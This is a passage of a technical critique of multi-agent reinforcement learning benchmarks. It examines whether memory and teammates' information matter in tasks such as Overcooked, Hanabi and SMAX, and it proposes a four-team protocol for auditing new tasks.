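Tessera and colleagues also tested whether noise does more harm to policies that rely more on their current observations. They added random errors to the observations of feed-forward IPPO agents, with a standard deviation of up to half that of each feature. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where agents relied more on the observation, than in Simple Reference. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison covers only two tasks, which also differ in the kind of information agents need. Simple Spread depends on exact positions, while much of the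 important information in Simple Reference consists of colours and messages, which take only a few distinct values and so remain readable despite moderate noise.

### When memory doesn't raise the score

If agents perform no better with memory than without it, the current observation may contain everything they need, or they may not have learned to use the memory during training.

The negative gaps suggest that such failures were common. A recurrent network can learn not to use its memory, so it should be able to match a feed-forward one. Yet on Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages layout, the recurrent agents typically scored 220 points less, or 11 soups per episode. The gap was also negative on 9 of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, including −60.6 on the simple Demo Cook layout. The statistical test can detect only gains, so a large loss counts the same as no difference. The count of 0 out of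 11 is therefore weak evidence that memory is useless in OvercookedV2.

Memory might also matter less there than the hidden recipe suggests, because an onion that one cook leaves on the counter stays there as a message, which the partner can read later without remembering anything.

In Hanabi, memory raised the average score by only 0.279 points, which was not significant. Tessera and colleagues blame the algorithms, which they think failed to use recurrent networks effectively. A year earlier, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, had also found no clear gain from memory, but they blamed the benchmark because its observations included the entire discard pile. By default, the simulator also gives agents a record of what past hints have established, so they have much less to remember. Retraining without that record would help settle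 the question, since the algorithms must be able to use memory if recurrent agents then do better than feed-forward ones.

A team can also learn behavior that makes memory unnecessary. The 2025 paper shows this with a game in which four agents choose actions and earn points by predicting one another's choices. Recurrent agents averaged 9.97 points and feed-forward agents 9.59. Agents with no observations still scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without. The agents had settled into predictable habits, so they had little need to watch each other. When two of the four were replaced by scripted agents that cycled through the actions, all versions scored between 4.0 and 4.8.

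New agents then trained alongside such scripted partners, which started each episode at a random point in their cycle. Recurrent agents now learned to predict their partners, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The change in the partners' behaviour made memory more useful, even though the rules of the game stayed the same.

### Why private information flow should be zero

In a decentralised team, an agent chooses its action using only its own history, its current observation and its own random draw. If we know that history and observation exactly, nothing a teammate knows can help us predict the action. The scout's knowledge affects the guard only through a light that the guard sees, and private information flow is calculated conditional on everything the guard has seen. The exact private information flow is therefore zero for every decentralised team, even one that communicates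 perfectly.

The positive values must come from approximation. Exact repeats of a situation are rare, so the program estimates uncertainty by comparing each situation with similar ones. This captures agent *j*'s situation only roughly, and agent *i*'s view of the same scene can supply some of the missing detail. Private information flow may therefore appear because two agents see related things, even if neither needs the other's information.

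The use-of-history measure can help check for this kind of error, because its exact value is zero for any feed-forward policy. On the four-agent Ant task in MABrax, the estimate was 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO, far higher than the 0.02 for recurrent IPPO, which can use history.

Shuffling doesn't correct this error. The error arises only when an agent's actions depend on its current observation and the program accounts for that dependence imperfectly. Shuffling breaks the connection between the actions and everything else, including that observation, so the shuffled data can't reproduce the error.

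The same argument applies to same-step coupling between feed-forward agents, because their actions are independent once their observations are known. Influence over time avoids the problem because its formula leaves out agent *j*'s current observation, through which a teammate's earlier action can affect *j*.

Hanabi players constantly need information that only their partner has, yet the audit found no private information flow in the game. Its estimates for Hanabi may also be too low in general. The released software comes with a warning that it can smooth away real differences when there are many possible actions. With its default settings and Hanabi's 20 actions, it adds the equivalent of 10 imaginary observations to every 25 real ones. In the 2025 paper, the mutual information between observations and actions in Hanabi was 69% of its maximum. The audit put reliance on the current observation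 at only 10% to 14%, even though its scaling should make the same amount of information look at least as large.

In Overcooked, 1 of 5 layouts passed, compared with 9 of 11 in OvercookedV2, which its designers built around hidden information. Tessera and colleagues see this rise as support for their measure. But they trained two set-ups on Overcooked and four on OvercookedV2, so each OvercookedV2 layout had twice as many chances to pass. Also, five of the 11 layouts are kitchens from the original game with limited sight, and at least three of those must have passed. The highest value, 0.13, came from one of these five rather than from a kitchen designed around a hidden recipe.

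### A low bar for finding a dependence

Taking the maximum over agents and set-ups makes it easier to declare a property present, so the method is conservative, as Tessera and colleagues describe it, only about declaring a property absent. If there is no dependence and each set-up is equally likely to land above or below its baseline, at least one of four independent set-ups will pass with probability 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 94%.

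The software's default setting requires a margin of at least 0.01, which makes such accidents rarer but is still lenient. All five original Overcooked layouts count as showing same-step coupling, with values of only 0.01 to 0.02. A stricter rule would require the value to exceed, say, 95% of many shuffled results and apply the same maximum to the shuffled data.

Even a strong dependence doesn't show that one agent influences another. Suppose two soldiers retreat whenever they see an enemy, and one of them always sees it a step earlier. The first soldier's past then helps predict the second's action, although the second would have retreated anyway. The audit's rule for influence over time refers to "genuine causal influence", but Tessera and colleagues state elsewhere that their measures capture only statistical dependence. To test for influence, a researcher could change the first soldier's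 action at random and see whether the second behaves differently.

### Memory in SMAX and open-loop play in SMAC

Memory helped on all nine SMAX maps with fixed line-ups. This seems to conflict with the finding that open-loop policies do well on many SMAC maps.

The two findings are compatible because memory can let an agent keep track of time. The open-loop policies received the time step. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* lists health, positions, actions and unit types among SMAX observations but doesn't mention a time step. A recurrent agent could therefore count steps, replay a fixed sequence of moves and beat a feed-forward one without remembering anything about the enemy.

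The sizes of the gains fit this explanation better than they fit the idea that memory mainly recovers hidden information. The gains were largest on 2s3z (1.24), 3s5z (1.17) and 8m (1.13), and open-loop policies matched ordinary ones on the first two of these maps in SMAC. On 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, where open-loop policies failed, the gains were only 0.36, 0.34 and 0.17. But these maps are also hard, so both kinds of agent may have scored badly on them.

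The opponents also differ, since SMAX's scripted enemies chase the units they can see and tend to stick to their targets. Measuring how much each factor contributes requires training open-loop policies in SMAX, as well as feed-forward policies that receive the time step.

### Changing the information instead of the network

Tao and colleagues test for hidden information in single-agent tasks more directly. They call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher than agents with less, all else being roughly equal. The audit's memory gap compares different networks that receive the same observations, so it can miss the value of hidden information if the recurrent network fails to learn. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing agents that receive different observations.

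In the T-Maze task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows the agent whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. The agent earns 4 points for turning correctly and loses 0.1 for turning the wrong way. Ignoring discounting, an agent that has forgotten the sign can only guess, which earns (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 on average. An agent that can still see the sign at the end earns 4. Memory can therefore add up to 2.05 points, whether or not a particular recurrent agent learns the task.

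The upper score must be one the agent could reach. In Battleship, an agent that sees the ships can sink them without a miss, which memory alone would not make possible. For the upper score, Tao and colleagues therefore used the calculated score of a player that makes the best use of its past hits and misses. In other tasks, they gave the agent a tidy record of everything it had observed.

They also found that settings such as the number of simulations running in parallel strongly affect the results. After tuning, all three of their memory-based methods beat the memoryless agent in games such as Battleship, where an earlier benchmark had suggested that memory doesn't help. This makes the lack of a gap in Hanabi look less conclusive, because the audit's appendix lists separately tuned settings for MPE, SMAX and Overcooked but only a single set for Hanabi.

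Tao and colleagues left multi-agent tasks to other benchmarks. Applying their idea to a team requires some care, because the full state gives an agent both the information it has forgotten and the information only its teammates have seen.

### Equal scores and different teamwork

The tests so far concern what agents need to know, but they don't show whether agents that have the information use it to work together well. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) supplements the score by counting events in four areas: agents getting in each other's way, joint tasks completed, how the work is divided, and wasted time or actions.

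In Cardei and colleagues' own test environment, agents choose among tasks spread over a map. If several pick the same task, the closest one gets it and the others must idle for a step. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of training methods across nine versions of this environment. In 121 of them, the two methods' returns differed by at most 1%. Of these 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in how often agents picked the same task, and 38 in forced idling.

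A twofold difference can be trivial if both teams rarely clash, so the ratios need to be read together with the counts. A follow-up experiment that penalised agents for losing such conflicts makes the result more convincing. The penalty reduced the conflict rate by 22.4% for one method, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL, while returns changed by less than 0.4%. Returns therefore barely reflected a real change in behaviour, though it is equally possible that the conflicts hardly mattered for the task.

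The counts are more clearly useful in Level-Based Foraging, where the return doesn't depend on how quickly a team collects the food. With two agents and full sight, MAPPO scored 0.984 and IQL 0.994, but IQL's agents made 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it 16% faster. With limited sight, IQL was about 20% faster than MAPPO and IPPO, with nearly the same return.

A single count can be misleading, however. In a warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, largely because they achieved so little. They averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's robots averaged 2.7 and blocked each other 14 times as often. Both averages are far below the 27 deliveries that Papoudakis and colleagues reported for MAPPO with four robots in a warehouse of the same size, so they are weak evidence of how well either method can perform.

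### Auditing a new task

A researcher with a new task can combine these ideas by training four kinds of team:

1. Open-loop agents receive only the time step and their own number. The simulator should not also give them a list of available actions, since in SMAC this revealed whether enemies were in range.
2. Reactive agents also receive their normal observations, but have no memory.
3. Recurrent agents receive the same information and have memory.
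4. Full-state agents receive the complete state while acting, not just during training. Training them both with and without memory shows whether the type of network affects the score.

All four should receive the time step, so that any benefit attributed to memory doesn't come merely from counting steps. Each needs to be tuned separately, with equal effort, and trained at least ten times. The researcher should also decide in advance how small a gap must be to count as negligible, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large.

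The scout and guard example shows how to read the results. This time, the guard can't move until the fifth and last step, when it must block one road. The team earns 1 point if the guard picks the correct road. The table gives the best possible average scores.

| Version of the task | Open-loop | Reactive | Recurrent | Full-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy always takes the north road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
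| The scout's light stays visible to the end | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The scout's light is visible only at the first step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The guard itself sees the enemy, but only at the first step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody on the team sees the enemy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If all four teams score the same, as when the enemy always goes north, the hidden information doesn't matter. If reactive agents beat open-loop ones and memory adds nothing, the agents need to observe but not to remember. Memory can be unnecessary even when a teammate's information is essential, as with the light that stays on. It would also be unnecessary if the guard could start walking at once, because the guard's position would then store the message.

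A gap between recurrent and reactive agents suggests that memory is useful, but doesn't show whose information the agents remember. The two versions in which the guard briefly sees the light or the enemy have identical scores, but only the version with the light requires the scout. A researcher can tell them apart by removing the light from the guard's observations and retraining. The best score falls to 0.5 if the guard needed the scout and stays at 1 if it saw the enemy itself. In larger tasks, the comparison should remove only what a teammate communicates and keep the information the agent needs to avoid collisions or stay in formation.

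If only the full-state agents do well, the information may be unavailable to the team, or the agents may have failed to share it. Another run that gives every agent all its teammates' past and present observations distinguishes these cases. If that team also scores 0.5, no agent saw which road the enemy took. If it scores 1, at least one agent did, but the agents either had no way to pass the information on or never learned to. Calculating the best score by hand, or writing a simple signalling policy, would show whether they had a way to pass it on.

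Some patterns point to a problem in training rather than a property of the task. Each team in the list has at least as much information as the one before it, so its best possible score can't be lower. If recurrent agents score below reactive ones, as they did in much of Overcooked, the researcher should fix the training before drawing any conclusion about memory. If the two score the same, the researcher can test them on a version of the task that hides a fact the agents are known to need and could remember. If recurrent agents don't score higher on this version, as they should, the original tie isn't evidence about whether the task needs memory.
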